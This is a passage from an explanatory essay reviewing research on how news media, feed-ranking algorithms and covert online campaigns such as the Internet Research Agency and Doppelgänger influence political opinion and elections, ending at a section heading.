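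The wording of a story can influence people even if the facts in it stay the same. Researchers call a story's choice of words and angle its framing. In 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency whose copy many newspapers reprint, stopped using the term "illegal immigrant". In *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), Milena Djourelova compared outlets that relied heavily on the agency with outlets that relied on it less. People exposed to the change through their local media, few of whom can have known about it, showed less support for restrictive immigration policies.

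Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which subjects people consider important, whatever they conclude about them. It is usually hard to measure because editors choose subjects their readers already care about. To get around this, King, Schneer and White spent years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to take part in the experiments reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). In each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and randomly chose which week the articles would run.

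Across 35 such experiments, about three extra articles increased Twitter posts on the whole policy area by an estimated 19.4 per cent on the first day, and the effect had vanished by the sixth. Over the week there were 13,166 extra posts, an increase of 10.4 per cent over a normal week. The headline figure of 62.7 per cent is higher because it compares the week's extra posts with a single normal day. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally, as did men and women. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 points towards the articles' position, but this may reflect who chose to post rather than anyone changing their mind.

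Those are large effects for a few small outlets, and larger ones may do more. When the New York Times broke a story on fracking and drinking water in a quiet week, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 per cent for a day, though this was an informal observation with no comparison week. But the researchers chose quiet weeks for the experiments, and a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* generated about a hundred times as much Twitter activity as even the 13,166 posts. The experiments also don't show what happens if the same owner runs stories this way every week. The audience might absorb the owner's priorities or get bored with them.

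### Getting people to act

A broadcaster can change the outcome of an election without changing anybody's preferences if it affects who votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think the main effect of Fox News may have been to get people in Democratic districts who would otherwise have stayed at home to vote Republican, though they found the evidence for this less consistent than the evidence on vote share. In Russia, by contrast, NTV lowered turnout by 3.8 points, perhaps because some of the government's supporters lost their enthusiasm without finding an opposition party they liked.

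During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded the year before, urged its listeners to kill the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with good and bad reception, which varied because hills sometimes blocked the signal. He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the overall violence, to the station. Much of the effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, as people who heard the broadcasts apparently drew in others who hadn't.

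The figure warrants caution because people in villages that could receive RTLM did not necessarily listen to it, and those villages may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to radio. Prosecutions are also an imperfect record of who took part, since they depend on surviving witnesses and on how each local court worked. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, had already argued in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) that the timing, content and range of the broadcasts don't fit the popular view of radio as a primary cause. The men he interviewed mostly described being recruited in person by other men.

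The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the estimate is right, about 90 per cent of the violence would have happened without the station, though the other 10 per cent still represents an enormous number of deaths. RTLM also broadcast during a war, when soldiers, officials and militias were already organising its listeners to kill. The estimate is therefore not evidence that a radio station could cause a genocide in a country at peace.

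### When people take control of the media

People have already tried most of what the Omegas do with news channels, including buying them, bribing their owners and depriving their competitors of money.

Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of local television stations in the United States, bought more stations in 2017. *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain, compares their news programmes with those of other stations in the same markets. Under Sinclair, the stations covered national politics more and local politics less, and their coverage moved to the right. They also lost a small part of their audience, which suggests that Sinclair wasn't just giving viewers what they wanted. The study measures content and audiences, but not how many viewers changed their minds.

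Owners can also run into trouble, as Sinclair did twice in 2018. It required news presenters across the country to read the same script, which warned viewers about biased and false news. The website Deadspin edited dozens of the recordings into one video of the presenters reciting the script together, and millions of people watched it. Sinclair's attempt to buy a rival, Tribune Media, collapsed after the federal regulator questioned whether Sinclair would secretly keep control of stations it had promised to sell.

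Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, bribed politicians, judges and the owners of television channels. He kept records of the payments and secretly filmed many of them. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used this evidence to compare the bribes in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004). The typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician, and judges received slightly less than politicians. Montesinos paid one channel five times as much as all the opposition politicians he bribed combined. McMillan and Zoido conclude that he regarded television news as the strongest check on the government's power.

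Montesinos bought control over what the main channels reported, and his contract with one of them gave him a say over its news. Baruch Ivcher, an owner who broadcast damaging stories, lost his citizenship and then his station. Fujimori won a third term in 2000, in an election that his opponent called fraudulent. The regime depended on hiding its bribes, so it needed every channel to stay quiet. But Montesinos had not bought Canal N, a small cable channel with relatively few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast one of his own videos, in which he handed cash to an opposition congressman. Other media repeated it, and the exposure brought down the regime. Within about ten weeks, Fujimori had fled to Japan and lost the presidency.

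Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary relied less on secrecy. After he returned to power in 2010, it turned public broadcasting into a government mouthpiece and spent state advertising money on friendly outlets, while businessmen close to his party, Fidesz, bought private ones. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets donated them to a single pro-government foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it of national strategic importance. Independent news sites survived, but in the 2022 election campaign the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on state television.

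Friendly media may have helped Fidesz win two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2014, 2018 and 2022, but the party had also won two-thirds in 2010, before it controlled most of the media, and it then rewrote the electoral rules in its own favour. Hungary has no comparison group like the towns without Fox News, so nobody can say with much confidence how many votes the friendly coverage won. Control of the media presumably helped most on subjects voters had little direct experience of, such as the intentions of foreign governments or the character of an opposition politician they had never met.

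In April 2026 Orbán lost to Tisza, the party of Péter Magyar, although the pro-government media had attacked Magyar for two years. Magyar was a former Fidesz insider, which made it harder to present him as a stranger or a foreign agent. Voters could also judge years of high prices and poor public services for themselves. Magyar had become famous in February 2024, after the independent site 444 revealed that the president had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. His interview about the government's corruption on the YouTube channel Partizán drew about two million views in a country of fewer than ten million people. From then on he spoke to voters mainly through Facebook and by touring the country town by town.

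## How much do social media feeds change minds?

Péter Magyar could bypass Hungary's pro-government media partly because Orbán's allies didn't own Facebook. But every large platform has an owner, whose staff decide how to rank posts in people's feeds.

In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of news audiences in 48 countries, 54 per cent of Americans said they had got news from social media or video platforms in the past week. For the first time, that was more than television (50 per cent) or news websites and apps (48 per cent). Across all 48 countries, 36 per cent used Facebook for news each week and 12 per cent used X. But only a quarter of American adults call social media their main source of news, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

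### How ranking works

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large platforms now default to an algorithmic feed, which software puts together in four steps:

1. It collects candidate posts. Twitter, now X, said in 2023 that it started with about 1,500 for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user didn't follow.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like, repost or reply to each candidate.
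3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the post its score.
4. It filters out some posts, such as those from accounts the user has blocked, and shows the rest roughly in order of score.

With three kinds of reaction, the score is

$$s = w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{repost}}\,p_{\text{repost}} + w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}}$$

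where each $p$ is a predicted probability and each $w$ a weight. The weights that Twitter published in 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose that a user's candidates include a local newspaper's report on a flood and an activist's insult about the other party, with these invented probabilities:

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
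|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood report | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.097 | 0.072 |
| Insult | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.300 | 0.050 |

With Twitter's weights, the insult scores three times as high as the flood report because people are more likely to reply to it. If the company cuts the reply weight below about 2.2, the flood report comes first. Both posts stay online, and the user has no easy way to notice the change.

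The company's engineers set the weights, on instructions from its managers or owner. Facebook began counting an "angry" reaction as worth five likes in 2017 and cut its value to zero in 2020, according to internal documents that the Washington Post described in 2021. Owners can also have engineers boost particular accounts. The newsletter Platformer reported in 2023 that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one of them got fewer views than a post by President Biden. Outsiders can't change the weights, but they can use fake accounts to like and reply to posts, which may lead the model to predict more likes and replies.

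### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments involving consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

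In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each platform and replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some of them for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. On Facebook, according to Iyer, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant change in users' knowledge of the election, turnout, polarisation on the issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

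*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which tested the common worry about echo chambers on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, the researchers showed users in the treatment group fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the comparison group. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources rather than the other side, and users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

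Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th.

Part of the explanation may be that even a large change to the feed removed very little politics. Political posts made up 6.9 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7 per cent. The comparison group saw an average of 267 posts a day, so at the median rate about 18 would have been political, and perhaps ten of those like-minded. Cutting the like-minded political posts by a third would remove three or four a day. The participants probably saw somewhat more politics than the median user, but the amount was still small next to everything else they heard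 during a presidential campaign.

For the most drastic experiment, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the others $25 to stay off for one week.

People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories. They took less part in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. The effects on polarisation, turnout and confidence in the election were close to zero. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during France's 2022 presidential election, in which leaving Facebook also reduced news knowledge.

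Allcott and colleagues also estimate that leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by 1.16 points. The result narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set in advance, which was adjusted for the number of outcomes they were testing, so it could easily be due to chance. But the estimate is larger than the 0.4 to 0.7 points that DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute to the arrival of Fox News in a town, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of Facebook on voting.

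### Experiments on X

Outside researchers have also changed X's feed without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under another title, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked American Democrats and Republicans to install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged any post with at least four. Before the experiment, flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

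The ten-day study ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers left everyone's feed alone for the first three days, then ran two experiments over the next week. In one, they moved flagged posts far down people's feeds, which reduced the number people saw by 91 per cent. In the other, they added flagged posts, which increased the number by 23 per cent. Each experiment had a comparison group with unaltered feeds.

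People rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of rising hostility in the United States. That comparison makes the effects sound large mainly because hostility has risen slowly, by less than one degree a year. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion.

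The uncertainty ranges for both main estimates extend almost to zero, so the effects could be very small, and nobody knows how long they lasted. The experiment also measured how participants felt about opponents, not how they voted. Still, about three-quarters of participants said the extension had no impact on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team hadn't removed any posts. A platform's owner could therefore make a population slightly angrier without deleting posts or publishing false statements.

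Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. People who switched were 4.7 points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. If everybody had kept to the assigned feed, the result on the investigations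 would imply a persuasion rate of about 7 per cent. That is within the 3 to 8 per cent range for the wider Fox News audience, although survey answers are easier to change than votes.

The algorithm's effect on the feed's content was less one-sided than these results might suggest. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the feed and liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent, so liberal posts remained almost twice as common. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, while the shares from political activists and entertainers rose. People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed.

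Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on opinions, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to. But people who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Only 1,206 participants were in this group, so the size of the effect of switching the algorithm on is rather uncertain. The effects also seem to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents. Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarisation. Similarly, when Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, the viewers changed some opinions but not their party.

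The experiment also does not show that Musk ordered a conservative tilt. He had bought Twitter the previous October, but an earlier study found that its algorithm already favoured right-wing posts under the former owners. If one side's posts attract more reactions, ranking by predicted reactions can favour that side without anyone intending it.

### Why the results differ

Researchers found effects on X but hardly any on Facebook, perhaps because the Facebook studies mostly took something away from people who had used the platform for years. If an algorithm influences people mainly by changing whom they follow, removing it for three months may come too late. The results on X are consistent with this explanation, since only switching the algorithm on had an effect. Sample size doesn't explain the difference. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations on a combined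 index of policy and news opinions, and the much larger echo-chamber experiment on Facebook could rule out effects of about that size on its own outcomes.

The researchers also changed different things about people's feeds. A chronological feed contains less of some kinds of polarising content but more of others, and these effects may offset each other. Posts from like-minded sources may have nothing to do with politics. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, on X, where politics made up about a third of what participants saw. They also excluded anyone whose feed contained less than 5 per cent political content, about a quarter of the people they screened, so their results apply only to X users who see at least some politics.

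In late 2020, Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue that these measures distorted the comparison between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Users on the chronological feed did see more posts from untrustworthy sources, but partly because Facebook had temporarily reduced such posts in the algorithmic feed. The same problem could affect the findings on attitudes, because switching off the algorithm while these measures were in place may have changed attitudes less than switching off the normal one would. This is a good reason not to assume the 2020 results apply to Facebook at other times, though it doesn't show that the normal algorithm would have had a large effect.

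Experiments that pay people to stay off Facebook can also miss effects that spread beyond its users, however large the sample. Suppose a false rumour about a candidate spreads through Facebook, then people repeat it at work and local newspapers report it. Her support falls from 45 to 40 per cent among Facebook users, and also among the people paid to stay off Facebook, because they hear the rumour elsewhere. Researchers would find no difference between the groups, even though Facebook lowered her support by five points. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture effects of this kind. Such experiments can instead overstate the national effect, because rival campaigns may cancel each other out across a whole country even if each of them persuades individual users.

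Economists can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing places instead of people, as they did with Fox News. In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz used the fact that Twitter first became popular at a festival in Texas in 2007. Counties connected to people who joined at the festival still had more Twitter users years later. They estimate that 10 per cent more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. So before Musk bought it, Twitter seems to have helped the Democrats on balance, whereas in 2023 its algorithm moved some users to the right. The two findings are compatible because the first is about the effect of the whole platform and the second is only about the effect of how it ranks posts.

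### Following the crowd

Users see how many other people liked a post. Social proof is the tendency to follow what others appear to think or do. It can be sensible, since a crowded restaurant is often better than an empty one, but it also means that anyone who can fake popularity can influence the people who see it.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether early votes affect later ones on a news website where users voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a single vote up or down as soon as they appeared, and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. By the end, the artificially upvoted comments had scores 25 per cent higher on average than the untouched ones.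 The website did not sort comments by score, so the artificial upvotes didn't raise scores by moving comments to a better position.

An artificial downvote had no lasting effect on the score. It attracted some more downvotes, but other users corrected it with upvotes. Artificial upvotes had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in some other subjects, such as general news.

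A later experiment on Reddit also found that a single fake vote can distort a score, but its results differed on which kind of vote has this effect. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger found that one random upvote raised the final score of a post by 11 per cent on average, but did not raise the scores of comments. Downvotes lowered the final scores of posts by 5 per cent and of comments by 37 per cent. Reddit normally shows higher-scoring items first, so an early vote there can change how many people see an item as well as what they think of it.

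Synthetic consensus relies on this psychological effect, using many fake voices to make a view seem widely held. The fake voices can influence the people who see them and also cause ranking software to show the post to more people. But neither voting experiment shows that people changed their political beliefs, since someone may upvote a comment because it looks popular and soon forget it.

The best evidence that social proof can make people act in politics comes from a Facebook experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections. On election day, researchers showed about 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, the experiment directly got about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because their friends had received the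 message. This indirect effect was limited to close friends, who probably also knew each other offline. A version of the message without the friends' pictures did not measurably increase turnout. Fake accounts that are strangers to the people they target may therefore be better at making an opinion look popular than at getting people to act on it.

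## What have human-run online campaigns achieved?

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind the Houston rallies, paid hundreds of people to pose as such strangers. Researchers know more about its campaign than about any other covert online campaign, because former employees talked to journalists, American prosecutors obtained some of its internal messages, and social media companies handed over its posts. It is also one of the few campaigns whose effect on voters anyone has tested.

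### Inside the Internet Research Agency

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government catering contracts and links to the Wagner mercenary group, funded and directed the agency. He did so on the Kremlin's behalf, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. By 2015 the agency had an estimated 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms while managers watched them on CCTV.

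One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on other employees' posts per shift, or one item about every four minutes. Staff received daily instructions on what to write about and what conclusion readers should reach. Managers penalised anyone who missed a quota or copied an old post.

In 2014 the agency set up a department for the United States, the "translator project", and sent two employees through nine states to gather information. More than 80 people worked on the project by July 2016, according to the Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, which announced criminal charges in February 2018. They used stolen or invented American identities and rented servers in the United States to hide where they were. They studied tens of thousands of comments by real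 Americans to learn how people argued online. One former employee said the department banned promoting Russia or Vladimir Putin, because Americans don't normally talk about Russia.

Most of a persona's posts were harmless and served to attract followers. The Facebook page "Army of Jesus" had more than 216,000 followers and mainly posted religious encouragement. On 1 November 2016, between two such messages, it claimed that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. About 6 per cent of the agency's tweets, 7 per cent of its Facebook posts and 18 per cent of its Instagram posts named Clinton or Donald Trump. The Senate Intelligence Committee warns against concluding from this that the agency had little interest in the election, because the harmless posts built the audience for the others.

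The agency supported Trump and attacked Clinton through both its right-wing and its left-wing personas. It targeted African Americans more than any other group. One of its most successful Facebook pages, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million reactions, comments and shares. Race and police brutality were the subject of 96 per cent of the agency's YouTube content. In some messages, it told Black voters to stay home or vote for a minor candidate. Its staff also persuaded real Americans to hold rallies, sign petitions and teach self-defence classes. After the election, they organised one rally for Trump and another against him in New York on the same day.

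Early press coverage concentrated on the agency's advertisements, which were a small part of its work. The agency spent about $100,000 on some 3,400 advertisements over two years, but its employees also wrote more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The $1.25 million a month often given as the agency's cost, including in one passage of the Senate report, was the budget of Project Lakhta, a larger operation that also ran propaganda inside Russia and in other countries. According to the Department of Justice, Project Lakhta's proposed budget for January 2016 to June 2018 was more than $35 million, only part of which was for the United States.

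The Russians named in the American charges were never tried, and prosecutors dropped the case against Prigozhin's Concord companies in 2020. But former employees and the platforms' data support the main account, and in 2023 Prigozhin said he had founded the agency. The indictment did not allege that the agency changed the result of the election.

### Two tests of its effect

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and the election. They also collected all of the roughly 1.2 billion posts from accounts these users followed, and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find the agency's posts.

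The Russian campaign could have reached an estimated 32 million Americans on Twitter in the eight months before the 2016 US election. Among survey respondents, 1 per cent accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures to it, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained on average about four posts a day from the Russian accounts (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and few of them needed persuading to vote for Trump.

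Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and respondents' positions on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were or how they voted. Their estimate for the vote is a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

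Even the top of that range is probably less than Trump needed. About 21 per cent of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, and a net 0.78 per cent of them switched from Clinton to Trump, the national margin would move by about a third of a point. To win the election, Clinton would have had to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. A campaign focused on those three states could still have shifted their margins by more than this national average.

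The study is weaker than its sample size suggests. One per cent of the respondents is only 15 people, so a few heavy users largely determine the results. The researchers could see what appeared in a feed but not what anyone read, and they did not randomly assign which accounts people followed. The study is also a poor test of the messages discouraging Black voters, because it covers only Twitter and exposure in its sample was concentrated among strong Republicans. Those messages appeared on Twitter too, but researchers who analysed the IRA's posts found many of them on Facebook and Instagram. Black turnout fell by seven points between 2012 and 2016, but Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot, and nobody has shown that the IRA contributed to the fall.

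An earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019), tracked people who had interacted with the agency's accounts. It used two surveys, in October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The study found no substantial effect on any of six outcomes, including hostility to the other party, opinions on issues and the number of political accounts people followed.

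About 19 per cent of the respondents had interacted with an IRA account, but these interactions made up, on average, only 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets. The best predictor of interaction was how many of the political accounts a person followed leaned towards their own party. Bail and colleagues suggest that the agency may have failed to polarise people because it mostly reached those who were already polarised.

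Their main comparison is weak, however, because it includes only 44 people who first interacted with the agency between the two surveys. A simple comparison of those 44 with the 1,106 people in the other group has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. Their statistical model may be somewhat more precise, but an effect of 0.12, the size Gauthier and colleagues found for X's algorithm, would still be hard to detect. A second analysis, covering February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had interacted with the agency. It also found no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative.

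By late 2017, Twitter had removed many of the agency's accounts, so neither study covers the whole campaign. Together they make a large direct effect on Twitter users unlikely, but they don't rule out a small effect, an effect on other platforms, or influence through journalists or politicians who repeated the agency's claims.

### Distraction and imitation

China's government has run a much larger operation aimed at its own citizens. For years, journalists and academics mistakenly thought its purpose was to argue with the government's critics online, and believed that the government hired up to two million people to do this. People called them the "50c party" because they were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) per comment.

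In 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts from these emails, many of which workers had sent in to prove they had completed their assignments. They used these posts to identify similar ones elsewhere, and they estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year.

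Most of the posts praised China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime, and almost none argued with anyone. The people who wrote them ignored even vicious criticism of the government. King and colleagues also examined posts by users who had been accused by other users of belonging to the 50c party. Of those posts, 65 per cent were arguments or taunts and only 5 per cent were cheerleading, so the accusers had apparently picked the wrong people.

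King and colleagues think the government aims to change the subject when a discussion could lead to protests. The posts are well coordinated in timing and content, which fits this explanation. Distraction also requires less skill than persuasion, since the writer doesn't need to understand the critic's argument or win anyone over. But King and colleagues inferred the government's aim from what its employees wrote, and did not measure whether readers were distracted. The government can also control discussion by deleting posts and arresting people, which a foreign operator cannot do.

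In 2022 the Russian contractor Social Design Agency began a campaign that imitated news outlets instead of ordinary people. It became known as Doppelgänger, German for "look-alike". The agency copied the design of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and the *Guardian*, put invented articles on websites with similar addresses, and spread the links through fake accounts and advertisements. It later copied American outlets, including Fox News. In September 2024 the US government seized 32 web domains that it said the campaign had used.

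In the same month, journalists in several countries reported on leaked SDA files. According to the files, the agency's bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. This figure doesn't measure how many people saw the comments. The agency also collected Western news stories and official warnings about Doppelgänger and presented them to its clients as evidence of success.

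Other Russian operators have similar incentives. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a summary of a talk by the Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro, says that Russian operatives have low competence and use performance measures that inflate the impact of their work. An official in Moscow can't easily check whether a fake newspaper changed any votes in Germany, so the contractor has an incentive to report what it can count.

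### The 2016 leaks

People who think foreign campaigns can decide elections have better examples than the IRA's posts or Doppelgänger's websites. The first is the theft and publication of Democratic emails in 2016. American investigators established that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible. The Senate Intelligence Committee calls the release of hacked material another core part of Russia's attack on the election.

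WikiLeaks published almost 20,000 emails from the Democratic National Committee on 22 July 2016, three days before the party's convention. They showed staff favouring Clinton over her rival Bernie Sanders and led to the resignations described earlier. On 7 October, WikiLeaks began to publish emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and it released more almost daily until the election. The IRA's Twitter activity had risen sharply on 6 October. The Senate Intelligence Committee thinks the timing deserves further scrutiny, but it doesn't by itself show that the two operations were coordinated.

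The GRU did not need to build a large audience of its own, because American news organisations reported on the emails. Two days after the first Podesta emails appeared, tens of millions of people watched a presidential debate moderator ask Clinton about a passage in them from one of her private speeches. The material was genuine and much of it was newsworthy, so editors had good reasons to cover it regardless of who had stolen it.

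Whether the leaks changed the result is disputed. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russia probably helped Trump win, largely because the stolen emails changed what the news covered in the last weeks of the campaign. The agenda-setting experiments described earlier make this plausible, since a few articles in small outlets changed what people discussed online.

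But several other large stories broke in those weeks. A recording of Trump boasting about groping women came out on the same day as the first Podesta emails, and on 28 October the FBI reopened its investigation into Clinton's use of a private email server. Many voters may have confused the server with the hacked emails. News of the leaks also reached every part of the country, so researchers have no comparison group. The margin was under one point in each of the three decisive states, so the leaks, like many other things, could have tipped the election.

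A similar leak in France in 2017 had a very different outcome. Hackers published thousands of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign less than two days before the presidential runoff, just before a legal ban on campaigning began. The electoral commission asked the media not to publish the contents, and most complied. Macron won with 66 per cent of the vote. The case shows how much the effect of such a leak depends on whether editors publish it, though it doesn't show that coverage would have made Macron lose, because he was already far ahead.

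### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate for president of Romania, was in single digits in most polls until shortly before the first round on 24 November 2024. He came first with 23 per cent, or about 2.1 million votes. His videos had been very popular on TikTok, and he had declared no campaign spending.

On 4 December, Romania's president declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. According to the reports, some 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The declassified documents compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere but contained no proof that Russia had directed this one. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already started voting in the second round.

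Later findings made the case less clear. In one part of the campaign, influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and many comments under their videos named Georgescu. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for these videos to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The party denied that it had meant to help Georgescu.

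TikTok removed some small networks of fake accounts but told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. A Republican-led US House committee hostile to European regulation of social media published this statement in February 2026. Romania's prosecutors, however, accused Russia in September 2025 of a long campaign to influence the country's politics. They also charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to seize power after the annulment, which he denies.

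It is therefore well established that hidden money and inauthentic accounts promoted Georgescu. It is still uncertain who organised them and how many of his 2.1 million votes they won. The authorities barred him from the new election in May 2025, but George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41 per cent in the first round before losing the second. A secret TikTok campaign from the previous autumn can hardly explain that many votes. Many Romanians evidently wanted a candidate from outside the established parties, and TikTok may have helped them settle on the same one. In a crowded first round, that could matter more than changing anyone's political views.

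The Romanian case also shows that a campaign can have a serious political effect even if nobody knows how many people it persuaded. The court cancelled a national election partly because of what officials believed had happened on TikTok. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

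### The wider pattern

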